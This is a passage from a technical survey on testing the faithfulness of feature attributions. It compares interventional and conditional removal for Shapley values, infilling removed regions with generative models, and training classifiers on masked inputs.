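| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.116 | 0.113 | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.073 | 0.069 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| VOC, ResNet50 | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.120 | 0.083 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| VOC, VGG16 | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.072 | 0.059 | 0.68 | 0.43 |

On ImageNet, RISE and RISE+ score similarly on every measure. On VOC, RISE+ does worse than RISE on the ordinary deletion test with both classifiers but better on Deletion+. The reversal is due entirely to the inlier scores. RISE+ left the model's output higher on average, but the images on which it stayed high had lower inlier scores, which improves the Deletion+ result.

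The low inlier score could partly reflect RISE+ removing the object more thoroughly, leaving an image that resembled no class. That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because more thorough removal should also have improved the ordinary deletion score, which got worse.

Applying the discount to the fall in output, s · [f(x) − f(r(x, S))], would reverse the incentive, because a fall on an unfamiliar image would count for less. But the inlier score measures resemblance to the known classes, so it also drops when the test removes the object cleanly, and this version would penalise an accurate attribution for finding the right pixels.

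## Whether removal should respect the model or the data

The out-of-distribution objection relies on f*(S), the output the model would give if the features in S were missing but the input still resembled its training data. When features are correlated, researchers disagree about what "missing" means. Suppose a credit model uses an applicant's income and monthly spending, which tend to rise together. To remove income, a tester could draw a replacement at random from all applicants, but this might pair a low income with high spending. The tester could instead draw it from applicants who spend a similar amount, which gives a realistic applicant but keeps much of the information about income.

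### Interventional and conditional removal

Most of the debate concerns the Shapley value, which needs a value function v(K), the output to expect when only the features in K are known. Write xₖ for the values of the kept features and Xᵣ for randomly drawn values of the removed ones. Interventional removal draws Xᵣ without regard to the kept values:

v(K) = E[f(xₖ, Xᵣ)]

Conditional removal draws Xᵣ only from cases that match the kept values:

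v(K) = E[f(xₖ, Xᵣ) | Xₖ = xₖ]

Sarpong and Commey note that the two functions agree when the features are independent. They treat a fixed baseline, such as zero, as the limiting case of interventional removal in which every draw gives the same value.

A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the value function v when that feature is added, taken over all orders in which the features can be added. A different v can therefore give a different attribution even if the model and the input stay the same.

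### Two coins that always match

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a minimal example. Two features, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and are always equal, like two records of the same coin flip. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂. For the input (1, 1), the value functions are:

| Features kept | Interventional v | Conditional v |
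|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Interventional and conditional removal differ only when x₂ is kept and x₁ is removed. Interventional removal then draws x₁ from a new flip, while conditional removal sets x₁ to 1, the only value consistent with x₂. With interventional removal, adding x₁ always raises the output by 0.5 and adding x₂ never changes it, so the Shapley values are (0.5, 0). With conditional removal, the first feature added gets the whole 0.5, so averaging over the two orders gives (0.25, 0.25).

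A deletion test that removes x₁ and restores it from x₂ shows no fall in the output, even though the model uses only x₁. A test that sets x₁ to 0 and leaves x₂ at 1 does detect this dependence, because the output falls from 1 to 0, but it relies on the input (0, 1), which never occurs.

The complete deletion curves differ in the same way. With interventional removal, the AUC is 0.625 if the attribution ranks x₁ first and 0.875 if it ranks x₂ first, so the test favours the right ranking. With conditional removal, both rankings get 0.875.

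The example also complicates the split between lost information and strangeness. If the conditional average defines f*(S), removing x₁ loses no information, and the whole fall on the input (0, 1) counts as an effect of strangeness. But the model uses x₁ on that input exactly as it does on every other, so a fall on an impossible input can be good evidence about what a model uses.

### The case for intervening

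Lundberg and Lee's original paper on SHAP defined its scores with conditional removal, but their software approximated this with interventional removal by assuming that features were independent. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that these attempts were mistaken because interventional removal is the right definition.

"Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI: A causal problem" distinguishes the features of a real person or object from the numbers entered into a program. Income may affect spending in the world, but a tester can change the income number in the program and leave the spending number alone. Because the inputs cause the output, the effect of an input is what happens when someone sets it, rather than what one would predict after observing it. In this setting, that effect is the interventional average, which can be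 calculated without knowing how the features influence one another in the world.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that conditional removal can give credit to a feature the model never uses. In one example, the model is f = y², so a second feature, x, has no effect. The input x = 5, y = 5 is very rare, and in all other cases x is 1 and y is 1 or 2. At that rare input, the output is 25, about 22.5 above average. Conditional Shapley values give half of that difference, about 11.25, to x, because y is always 5 when x is 5. They warn that such a result could lead someone checking a model for fairness to conclude wrongly that it uses a feature.

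Conditional removal also works poorly when data are sparse. If every value in an input is unique in the training data, any one of them identifies the whole row. Every feature then gets equal credit, regardless of which features the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi examined a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on records from 442 patients, that used only three of its ten features. Conditional removal also gave credit to the seven unused features. Averaging over similar rows instead of exact matches made the attributions less sensitive to noise, but they then depended on how similar the rows had to be.

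Sundararajan and Najmi prefer Shapley values computed with a fixed baseline, which always assign zero to a feature the model does not use. They concede that mixing baseline values with original ones is likely to produce unrealistic inputs.

### The case for staying close to the data

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, start from a different requirement, that v(K) should resemble the model's prediction when someone knows only the features in K. The conditional average is the best estimate of that prediction under squared error. They point out that features in real data are rarely independent, and develop several ways to estimate the conditional distribution, such as fitting a normal distribution or giving more weight to training rows that resemble the input.

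In a test on a linear model with three equally correlated features, all their methods were more accurate than the standard version of SHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models on correlated data and found interventional values more accurate.

The results conflict because the two groups measured error against different reference values. Aas and colleagues used the exact conditional Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues used each coefficient multiplied by the feature's difference from its mean, which for a linear model is the interventional Shapley value. Each group showed that its method was better at estimating Shapley values under its own definition, so neither experiment can show which definition is right.

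Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make a stronger case for conditional removal. The data manifold is the part of the input space that realistic data occupy. Two models can give the same output everywhere on it and still get different interventional explanations, because interventional removal also tests them off the manifold. In the coin example, f = x₁ and f = x₂ give the same output on all real inputs, so conditional removal explains them identically.

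Frye and colleagues conclude that interventional values can hide a model's dependence on sex that works through other features. They took a neural network that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the person's sex changed. The new network was as accurate as the original and agreed with it on over 98.5% of the data. The interventional value for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks.

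Sundararajan and Najmi's warning about fairness supports the opposite choice, but the two results are compatible. An auditor needs interventional removal to check whether the program reads the column for sex, but has a reason to use conditional removal to check whether its decisions reflect information about sex, even if the program never reads that column.

Frye and colleagues also studied an outlier detector. Each normal data point had 20 noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five readings were of the opposite value. The detector classified every point correctly, so an explanation of an outlier should give those five readings the highest scores. Interventional values failed in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two-thirds at the highest, while conditional values failed far less often.

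This answer key comes from how Frye and colleagues generated the data, not from what the detector computed, and Zhang and colleagues' AttributionLab experiments showed that a perfectly accurate model can ignore features that the data make relevant. But Frye and colleagues also examined the detector's outputs during the calculation. When they combined readings from different data points, the detector classified many of the combinations as outliers even without the five abnormal readings, so interventional removal was itself producing the outlier classifications it was supposed to explain.

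### Shuffling a column

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, make a related argument about permutation importance, which shuffles one column of a dataset and measures how much the model's error rises. The method is interventional removal averaged over many predictions. They note that in a dataset with columns for sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

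In one simulation, nine of ten features affected the outcome, and two of those nine had a correlation of 0.9. With random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks, the two correlated features ranked above three others that had the same effect on the outcome, and often above one with a larger effect. With linear models, the ranking was correct. Correlation therefore distorts the ranking only when the model is also flexible enough to behave differently where it has no data.

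A simpler simulation shows how this happens. The outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was closely correlated with x₁. Within the range of the data, the random forest's predictions varied almost entirely with x₁. In regions with no data, where one feature was high and the other low, the predictions also varied with x₂. Shuffling x₂ moved many points into those regions, so x₂ looked important.

Interventional removal accurately describes the forest here as a mathematical function, because the forest's output does change with x₂ in the empty regions. But that dependence hardly affects its predictions on ordinary data. The coin model is a favourable case for intervention because its output doesn't depend on x₂ anywhere, and fitted models are rarely so completely independent of a feature.

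Hooker and Mentch recommend either drawing the feature's replacement values from its conditional distribution given the other features or retraining the model without the feature. Both methods reduce the importance of correlated features. In a linear model, ordinary permutation importance is proportional to the squared coefficient times the feature's variance. The conditional version uses only the variance that remains once the other features are known. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, 19% of the variance remains, so each feature's importance falls by 81% although its coefficient stays the same. If the features match perfectly, like the coins, the importance of each is zero.

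*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an "ongoing debate" about when to use each kind of Shapley value, and lists the difficulty of estimating conditional averages as a disadvantage of conditional removal. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues side with Hooker and Mentch and propose three alternatives that reduce or eliminate extrapolation. One is based on knockoffs, artificial features that imitate the correlations of the real ones.

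### Letting the purpose decide

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right definition depends on the question. Interventional values are "true to the model" and suit questions about a particular model, while conditional values are "true to the data" and suit questions about the world the data describe.

Their first example is a lender that has to explain its decisions to applicants. They trained a logistic regression on peer-to-peer loans to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to their average, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking.

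This is a deletion test with a mean baseline, and the result follows largely from its design. In a logistic regression, setting a feature to its average lowers the log-odds by the coefficient times the feature's difference from the average, which is also the feature's interventional Shapley value. The test also treats every feature, including age, as something an applicant could change. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing a baseline that shares the applicant's unchangeable features, so that those features get no credit.

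The second example concerns a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to use only a few features from a correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they also gave credit to genes that the lasso had left out.

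However, interventional values did about as well when Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional estimates took six hours on a laptop. For a scientist interested in the data, training a more suitable model may be better than changing how features are removed.

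Chen and colleagues think being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI. The outlier detector and the random forest show a limit to that advice, since interventional removal can accurately reflect how a model behaves on inputs it will never receive.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a middle position that depends on how the features influence one another in the world. To keep a feature, the tester imagines that someone set it to its observed value and lets any effects on other features follow. If a common cause determines both coins, setting x₂ to 1 does not change x₁, and the Shapley values are (0.5, 0), as with interventional removal. If x₂ determines x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also makes x₁ equal to 1, and the values are (0.25, 0.25), as with conditional removal. The tester has to know which causal structure is correct and can't learn this from the coin data, because both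 structures produce the same flips.

### What each kind of deletion test measures

A deletion test requires the same choice. The table shows four ways to remove x₁ from the input (1, 1), assuming for the last one that the model's task is to predict the coin.

| How the tester removes x₁ | Average output | Fall | What the fall measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets it to 0 | 0 | 1 | The effect of changing this input to one particular value |
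| Draws it from all the data | 0.5 | 0.5 | The effect of replacing this input with typical values |
| Draws it to fit x₂ | 1 | 0 | What x₁ adds to the information in x₂ |
| Trains a new model on x₂ alone | 1 | 0 | How much a model needs x₁ to do the task |

The last two rows can agree on real data too. Frye and colleagues used survey answers about ten drugs to predict whether people had taken LSD. They trained 1,024 random forests, one for every subset of the ten answers, and computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracy. These matched the conditional Shapley values of a single forest trained on all ten answers. They show that the two should converge as a model approaches the best possible predictor, because the conditional average then depends only on how well the kept features predict the outcome. For such a model, a conditional deletion test mostly measures which features are informative,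 not which ones the model uses.

If faithfulness means accuracy about what the model used, only the first two rows of the table test it directly. Their results are still open to the out-of-distribution objection, because the altered inputs may be impossible. Conditional removal avoids impossible inputs, but it can't penalise an attribution that assigns importance to an unused feature if that feature duplicates one the model uses. Making the replacement more realistic therefore changes what the test measures.

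Conditional removal is also hard to carry out. With the drug survey, Frye and colleagues could calculate the conditional averages directly from the data. These averages predicted the model's full output with a mean squared error of 0.0436, compared with 0.0634 for interventional removal. A generative model trained to fill in the missing answers had an error of 0.0536, so it closed only about half the gap. Generative infilling of images also only approximates conditional removal. A neural network trained to predict the random forest's output from incomplete answers had an error of just 0.0441, but this method requires training a new network for each model being explained.

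The conflict disappears if the tester removes correlated features together. Removing both records of the coin flip gives an average output of 0.5 under either definition, and every draw is a pair that occurs in the data. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing pairs of features jointly and then retraining, and Aas and colleagues propose reporting one combined score for each group of dependent features. However, a group score shows only that the model uses the coin flip, not which of the two records it uses.

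## Filling removed regions with plausible content

If a black patch confuses a classifier, a tester can fill the gap with something that could have been there. In infilling, a generative or statistical model proposes content that fits the rest of the input. Write xₖ for the kept part of the input and p(xᵣ | xₖ) for the model's distribution over the missing part. The tester draws m fills, runs the classifier on each completed input and averages the outputs:

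average output = (1/m) · Σ f(xₖ, xᵣ⁽ʲ⁾), with each xᵣ⁽ʲ⁾ drawn from p(xᵣ | xₖ)

Filling a removed region with plausible content is conditional removal, with a learned model in place of the true distribution. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, and a tester removes the dog's head from the image. If nine fills out of ten show another dog's head (output 0.9) and one shows a bush (output 0.4), the average output is 0.85. The measured fall is 0.05, even if the classifier relied heavily on the head.

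### Photographs

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, filled removed regions using a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Their attribution method, FIDO, searches for the smallest region that preserves the classifier's prediction when generated content replaces everything else. It takes about a minute per image on one graphics processor.

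Chang and colleagues also used infilling in the deletion test. On 1,533 ImageNet photographs, they removed pixels in order of score, filled the gaps with the GAN and counted how many pixels it took to lower the log-odds of the correct class by a given share. FIDO needed the fewest pixels when it used the same GAN. They concede that this version may suit the test better than its rivals do. But versions of FIDO that used a different generator or the average of nearby pixels also did better than versions that used blur or random colours.

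The paper compares the fills by removing random pixels from 1,000 photographs and measuring how confident the classifier remains. Confidence was highest with the two learned generators, which the paper counts in their favour. The higher confidence could mean that the images looked more natural, but it could also mean that the generators had restored the deleted evidence.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) adds a similar network, an inpainter, to three existing attribution methods. In one of the paper's photographs, the classifier recognised a freight car with a probability of 0.832. A grey patch over part of the car lowered this to 0.391. Greying out regions of the background lowered it to 0.003, although the car was still there.

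Across 1,000 photographs, a grey patch wholly outside the object changed the probability by 0.09 on average, and an inpainted patch changed it by 0.04. Greying out random regions, as LIME does, led the classifier to give about a fifth of the images one of three labels: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom. With inpainting, the labels were spread almost evenly. These results support the out-of-distribution objection because only the fill differed.

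The inpainter Agarwal and Nguyen used could replace a bird with matching background, but when given only the bird, it added feathers and beaks to the surroundings. An insertion curve starts with only the top-ranked pixels, which often belong to the object, so infilling is least reliable at the start of the curve.

### Words

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, applied the idea to text. They hide one word, use BERT to estimate the likelihood of every possible replacement, and average the classifier's outputs with those likelihoods as weights. BERT can estimate these likelihoods because it uses the words on both sides of a gap, unlike language models that generate text from left to right. The word's attribution is the log-odds of the original output minus the log-odds of the average. BERT's vocabulary has over 30,000 tokens, so they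 skip those with a likelihood below 0.00001.

In their example, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, which makes the comma look important. Replacing it with "not" lowers the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002 in that position, so it hardly affects the average.

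Kim and colleagues evaluated their method, input marginalisation, with a deletion test that also used BERT to replace the top-ranked words. They stopped after replacing 20% of the words because BERT was trained to fill only a few gaps at a time. On 700 sentences from film reviews, input marginalisation had an AUC of 0.497, compared with 0.528 for attributions computed with the padding token and 0.517 with an unknown-word token.

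In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) also found that input marginalisation came first on this test, and then showed how much that result depended on the test. They added a fourth attribution method and a second test, both of which delete a word and close the gap. Lower scores are better.

| Dataset and test | Input marginalisation | Padding token | Unknown-word token | Word deleted |
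|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, test deletes words | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | **0.424** |
| Film reviews, test uses BERT | **0.492** | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs, test deletes words | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | **0.251** |
| Sentence pairs, test uses BERT | **0.282** | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |

Each time, the attribution method that removed words in the same way as the test did best. Pham and colleagues then compared input marginalisation with simple deletion by removing the words each method ranked highest from the film reviews and retraining the classifier. With 10% of the words removed, accuracy fell to 74.6% under the deletion ranking and 76.2% under input marginalisation, a small but statistically significant advantage for deletion. None of their other retraining comparisons showed a significant difference.

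Pham and colleagues also identify a flaw that a better language model would not fix. In "a good stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a likelihood of 0.979. When BERT puts the original word back, the classifier's output doesn't change, so the average probability can fall by at most 0.021, even if the classifier depends entirely on that word. They randomised the classifier's weights three times, and the score for "stepping" stayed near zero each time.

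Realistic replacements helped more when many words were missing. LIME removes about half the words at once. Filling those gaps with BERT consistently improved its attributions in the tests with retraining, though not their agreement with human highlights.

### How the mask gives away the class

A fixed fill leaves the outline of the removed region in the image. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much the outline reveals. They use mutual information, written I(A; B), which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the filled image. Then:

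I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the total information about the class in the filled image. The first term on the right is the information from the pixels once the mask is known, and the second is the information from the mask alone. The third is the information the mask adds once the filled image is known. If the fill is a flat grey, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is close to zero and offsets almost none of the information in the mask.

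To estimate I(C; M), Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone. The masks held almost as much information about the class as the filled images did. Rong and colleagues conclude that this leak of class information through the masks affects many earlier evaluations, including the original deletion and insertion tests and ROAR. The effect is clearest in ROAR, where the retrained model can learn to predict the class from the masks' outlines. A classifier that never trained on masks might not respond to them in the same way.

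ROAD (Remove and Debias) does not retrain the model. It hides the outline of the removed pixels with noisy linear imputation, which sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours. Many of those neighbours are missing too, so the method solves for all the missing pixels together and then adds a little noise. If a tester removes the whole of a black cat from a white sofa, the gap becomes mostly white. But if the tester removes only scattered pixels from the cat, the method fills them with nearly the same black as their neighbours.

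### Diffusion infilling

Zhu and colleagues use a diffusion model in their test, Faithfulness Under the Distribution (FUD). A diffusion model turns random noise into a realistic image through many small steps. At each step, it estimates the score function ∇ log P(x), the direction in which the image x would become more probable. For one attribution and one level of removal, FUD works as follows:

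1. Keep the top-ranked pixels and replace the rest with random noise.
2. Change the image slightly in the direction of the score function.
3. Overwrite the kept pixels with their original values, so that only the gaps can change.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. During the last 5% of the steps, also push the image away from the predicted class y by subtracting ∇ log P(y | x).
5. Run the classifier on the finished image and record the probability of y.

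Repeating this with fewer pixels kept each time produces a curve. FUD removes the least important pixels first, so the probability should stay high for longer when the attribution is good.

Step 4 includes the push because a diffusion model given a cat's face will tend to draw the rest of the cat, and the classifier may then respond to what the model drew. Zhu and colleagues apply the push only in the later steps because a classifier's gradient is not very informative on an image that is mostly noise. Their pseudocode has the condition reversed and would apply the push in the early steps.

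On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, FUD's images were harder for the detector to spot than those from ordinary insertion and deletion, with an AUROC of 0.686 against 0.897 on ResNet-50. FUD's curves were also steadier, with a higher Kendall's τ for all eleven attribution methods on both classifiers. For Integrated Gradients, τ rose from about 0.22 to 0.69 on ResNet-50 and from 0.46 to 0.78 on ViT-B/16.

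Zhu and colleagues treat this steadiness as a sign of a more reliable test. But removing pixels in a random order could also produce a smooth decline if the fills were realistic enough, so a smooth curve is weak evidence that the ranking is right. Part of the improvement may also come from a difference in removal order, not from the fills. By definition, FUD removes unimportant pixels first, while an ordinary deletion test removes important ones first, and its curve drops early and then fluctuates near zero. Zhu and colleagues describe the steadiness test as removing important pixels, which leaves the order they used for FUD unclear.

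Their measures of image quality have a different problem: they give higher scores to images more similar to the original photograph. With half the pixels masked according to Integrated Gradients, FUD's images had a structural similarity of 0.948, where 1 means identical. Integrated Gradients produces speckled maps, so most missing pixels are next to kept ones, which help the diffusion model restore them. The classifier then sees nearly the whole photograph again, so its confidence is weak evidence about the half that FUD kept. Agarwal and Nguyen, by contrast, treated a low score on a closely related similarity measure as evidence that the fill had removed the object.

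The push away from the predicted class also changes what the test measures. Applied in full, it weights each plausible fill by 1/P(y | x). Suppose two fills are equally plausible, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other. Ordinary infilling averages these to 0.5. With the weighting, the second fill counts nine times as much as the first, and the average is 0.18. FUD applies the push only near the end but at four times its normal strength, so its effect is hard to predict. A fall in confidence could mean that the kept pixels lack evidence for the class, or that the fills were chosen to count against it.

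### The husky in the snow

Picard and colleagues make the main argument against infilling with an example adapted from Ribeiro and colleagues. A classifier labels a photograph "husky" only because there is snow in the background. A faithful attribution ranks the snow first, so a deletion test removes it first. The rest of the image shows a husky in a winter scene, so the generative model fills the gap with snow. The classifier's confidence stays high, and the faithful attribution gets a poor score. If an attribution wrongly ranks the dog first, the generative model replaces the dog with snow, which adds to the evidence the classifier uses.

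As with the two matching coins, the kept part of the input predicts the removed part, so the test can't detect that the classifier was using the removed part. The same thing happens in text when "stepping" is removed from "stepping stone."

In a second example from Picard and colleagues, a diffusion model filled in the same photograph under two masks, one random and one clearly structured. The completed images were almost the same and would have got similar deletion scores. Because of such cases, they want a fill that doesn't depend on the rest of the image, though they leave open that better generators could one day make infilling trustworthy.

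In FUD, the husky problem would favour a wrong attribution. If the attribution ranks the dog first, FUD keeps the dog and removes the snow, but the diffusion model may put snow back behind it. The push away from "husky" could prevent this only if its gradient comes from a classifier that relies on snow. Zhu and colleagues derive the method using the gradient of the classifier under test, but they describe their experiments as using a separate pretrained classifier. If that classifier recognises huskies by their faces, its gradient would not push the diffusion model away from snow.

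Using the tested classifier's own gradient would discourage snow, but the classifier could then lose confidence because of small patterns in the fill that have nothing to do with the attribution. Changing pixels against a classifier's gradient is a standard way to make adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network without looking different to a person. Zhu and colleagues give this risk as one reason for not testing images that keep only unimportant pixels.

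### Plausible fills compared with fixed values

Agarwal and Nguyen compared how much evidence different fills remove. They cut the bird out of each of 1,000 photographs, filled each hole in four ways and ran a classifier on the results.

| Fill | Images still classified correctly | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% | 1.000 |
| Blur | 26.4% | 0.941 |
| Grey | 13.3% | 0.731 |
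| Inpainting | 8.9% | 0.707 |
| Random noise | 4.4% | 0.692 |

They conclude that inpainting removes evidence more effectively than blur or grey. Random noise reduced accuracy even further, but accuracy alone can't show whether it removed more evidence or merely confused the classifier. Inpainting had an advantage here because each mask covered a whole bird. When an attribution marks only part of an object, the inpainter can use the visible part to rebuild the rest.

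Making test images harder to detect doesn't always require a generative model. With noisy linear imputation, which averages neighbouring pixels, Zhu and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.712 on ResNet-50 and 0.758 on ViT-B/16. This simpler method achieved almost nine-tenths of FUD's improvement over ordinary insertion and deletion on ResNet-50, and about half on ViT-B/16.

Inserting a fixed value takes almost no time. Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter took 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor. On ViT-B/16, FUD took about 4 seconds for each pair of image and attribution with the 100 diffusion steps that Zhu and colleagues used, or 0.4 seconds with 10 steps. At 4 seconds per pair, testing eleven attribution methods on 1,000 photographs takes about twelve hours for one classifier.

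Infilling also changes which attribution methods rank highest. FUD and insertion both keep the top-ranked pixels, so they should rank methods similarly if the fill made little difference. In Zhu and colleagues' results, the method that came first on insertion came tenth out of eleven on FUD. The rank correlation between the two tests, calculated from the published scores, is −0.02. Zhu and colleagues consider FUD's ranking more trustworthy but did not check either ranking against networks with known attributions, such as those in AttributionLab.

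Agarwal and Nguyen's results are harder to dismiss as a product of the test, because they used inpainting only to compute the attributions and then ran an ordinary deletion test that set pixels to zero. On ImageNet, inpainting still improved LIME's deletion score from 0.136 to 0.117 and the sliding-patch method's score from 0.200 to 0.177.

### Small perturbations instead of removal

Another option is to leave every feature in place and change it slightly. Nielsen and colleagues add a scaled-down copy of the attribution map to the image, so that pixels with higher scores change more, and measure how far the classifier's accuracy falls. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, replace the usual pixel changes with adversarial perturbations. They compared 16 kinds of attribution map and included simple baseline maps as sanity checks. Their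 metric was the only one to pass all the checks, and it ranked SmoothGrad first.

Small changes avoid black patches and invented content, but Zhu and colleagues object that the altered images often remain at the edge of the training distribution. Adversarial perturbations are an extreme case, because people design them to make a network respond abnormally to an image that looks ordinary.

Small perturbations also do not test the effect of removing a feature. For a tiny change of fixed overall size, the output changes most when the change is proportional to the gradient, so such a test tends to favour attributions that resemble gradients. SmoothGrad, which usually averages gradients, may have benefited from this in Nieradzik and colleagues' comparison. Like the gradient, such a test can also understate a feature's importance once the output has levelled off, because a small perturbation of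 the feature then barely affects the prediction, even if removing it would change the prediction completely.

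## Training the model on masked inputs

Another way to address the out-of-distribution objection is to add altered inputs to the training data and keep the removal operator unchanged, rather than use infilling to make the altered inputs look more like the existing data. A network trained on many partly blacked-out photographs, each with its correct label, can learn that a black patch is not evidence for any label. If its output still falls when a tester blacks out a dog, the unfamiliarity of black patches is a less likely cause.

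Hase and colleagues proposed this for text classifiers in 2021 and credit Vafa and colleagues with an equivalent method developed at the same time. Versions differ in detail, but masked training usually works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training examples and include clean copies of some or all of them.
2. For each example to be masked, draw a mask rate, which is the share of its features to remove.
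3. Pick that share of features at random and remove them with the operator that the deletion test will use.
4. Train the model on the clean and masked examples together, with the original labels.
5. When training ends, compute attributions for this model and run an ordinary deletion test on it.

The first four steps don't involve any attribution, so one trained model can be used to test every attribution method. ROAR instead needs a new model for each combination of method and removal level. Comparing 20 methods at 10 removal levels would take 200 training runs, and each method would have to score the whole training set as well as the test examples.

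Random masks also prevent mask outlines from leaking information about the class, a problem Rong and colleagues found in ROAR. If the tester draws masks without looking at the image or its label, the mutual information between mask and class, I(C; M), is zero.

### What masked training costs and changes

Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every example to each batch, keeping a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but raised BERT's accuracy on texts with random tokens missing by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the choice of removal method made almost no difference, though a gap of 2.23 points remained between attention masking and zero vectors with 80% of tokens removed. They left out averaging over plausible words because it took too much computation to use in training.

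Explanations scored very differently on models trained on masked inputs. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the best words found by a random search had a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points on ordinary models and 31.6 after masked training. The ranking of methods could also change. On the sentence pairs of SNLI, a search method called Anchors had a better sufficiency score than LIME on ordinary models (11.9 against 20.0, where lower is better) but a worse one after masked training (31.0 against 27.1).

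Hase and colleagues attribute the changes to the unfamiliar inputs that ordinary models receive. But they also computed new explanations for the new models, so some of the changes may come from differences between the networks.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, applied a similar procedure to RoBERTa on 16 datasets. They masked half of each batch, drawing a separate mask rate between 0% and 100% for each masked text. Performance on complete texts did not fall, although training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. On two synthetic reasoning tasks, the larger of their two models failed to converge in up to three of five runs. The unmasked half of each batch was necessary, because models trained only on masked texts lost accuracy and often failed to converge.

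They also tested the models on texts with every token masked. Such a text contains no information except its length, so a model should do at least as well as one that always predicts the most common class. RoBERTa did worse than this baseline after ordinary fine-tuning but reached it after masked training. Lost information can't explain a result below the baseline, so this is fairly direct evidence that masking itself disrupts an ordinary model's predictions.

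### Whether random masks prepare a model for chosen ones

Masked training helps only if the random masks resemble the ones that an attribution produces in the deletion test.

The number of removed features is the easier part to match. Suppose a text has 20 tokens and the trainer masks each with a probability of ½. Exactly two tokens will be missing from only about one text in 5,500, although a deletion test reaches that point almost at once. Drawing the mask rate r uniformly between 0 and 1 solves this, because every number of missing tokens k then has the same probability in a text of n tokens:

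P(k tokens masked) = ∫ C(n, k) · rᵏ · (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dr = 1/(n + 1), for r from 0 to 1

Hase and colleagues trained their models on complete texts and on texts with at least half the tokens missing. Their comprehensiveness test also removes 5%, 10% and 20% of the tokens, rates that training did not include.

Matching the pattern of removal is harder. Random masks scatter holes across a photograph and almost never remove a whole dog while leaving the lawn around it intact. In a film review, they rarely remove every word of praise and keep every complaint.

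Removing only the evidence for one label can mislead a model even when masked text is in-distribution. Madsen and colleagues score an attribution by how much further the model's performance falls when the highest-ranked tokens are masked than when random tokens are. On their scale, 100% means that performance drops immediately to its level on fully masked text. On film reviews, Integrated Gradients scored 105.6% when it separated evidence for the correct label from evidence against it. They point out that such attributions can exceed 100% by making the model predict the opposite label. For example, a mixed review labelled positive reads as negative once its praise is masked, so the model predicts the wrong label instead of guessing.

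Madsen and colleagues tested whether inputs masked according to attributions were out-of-distribution. They recorded the network's internal values on randomly masked validation texts. For each test text, masked according to an attribution, they calculated how extreme its internal values were relative to the recorded ones, and combined the results into one p-value for the whole test set. Only the models trained on masked inputs passed consistently. On one of the reasoning tasks, even these models failed when every token was masked, which Madsen and colleagues blame on the small number of fully masked texts in the validation data.

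They acknowledge that passing the check can't prove that the inputs are in-distribution. The check also starts from one internal value at a time, so it could miss an unusual combination of individually ordinary values. Still, it tests the right thing, because it uses the masks that the deletion test produces, whereas Hase and colleagues measured robustness only with random masks.

### Limiting what the test removes

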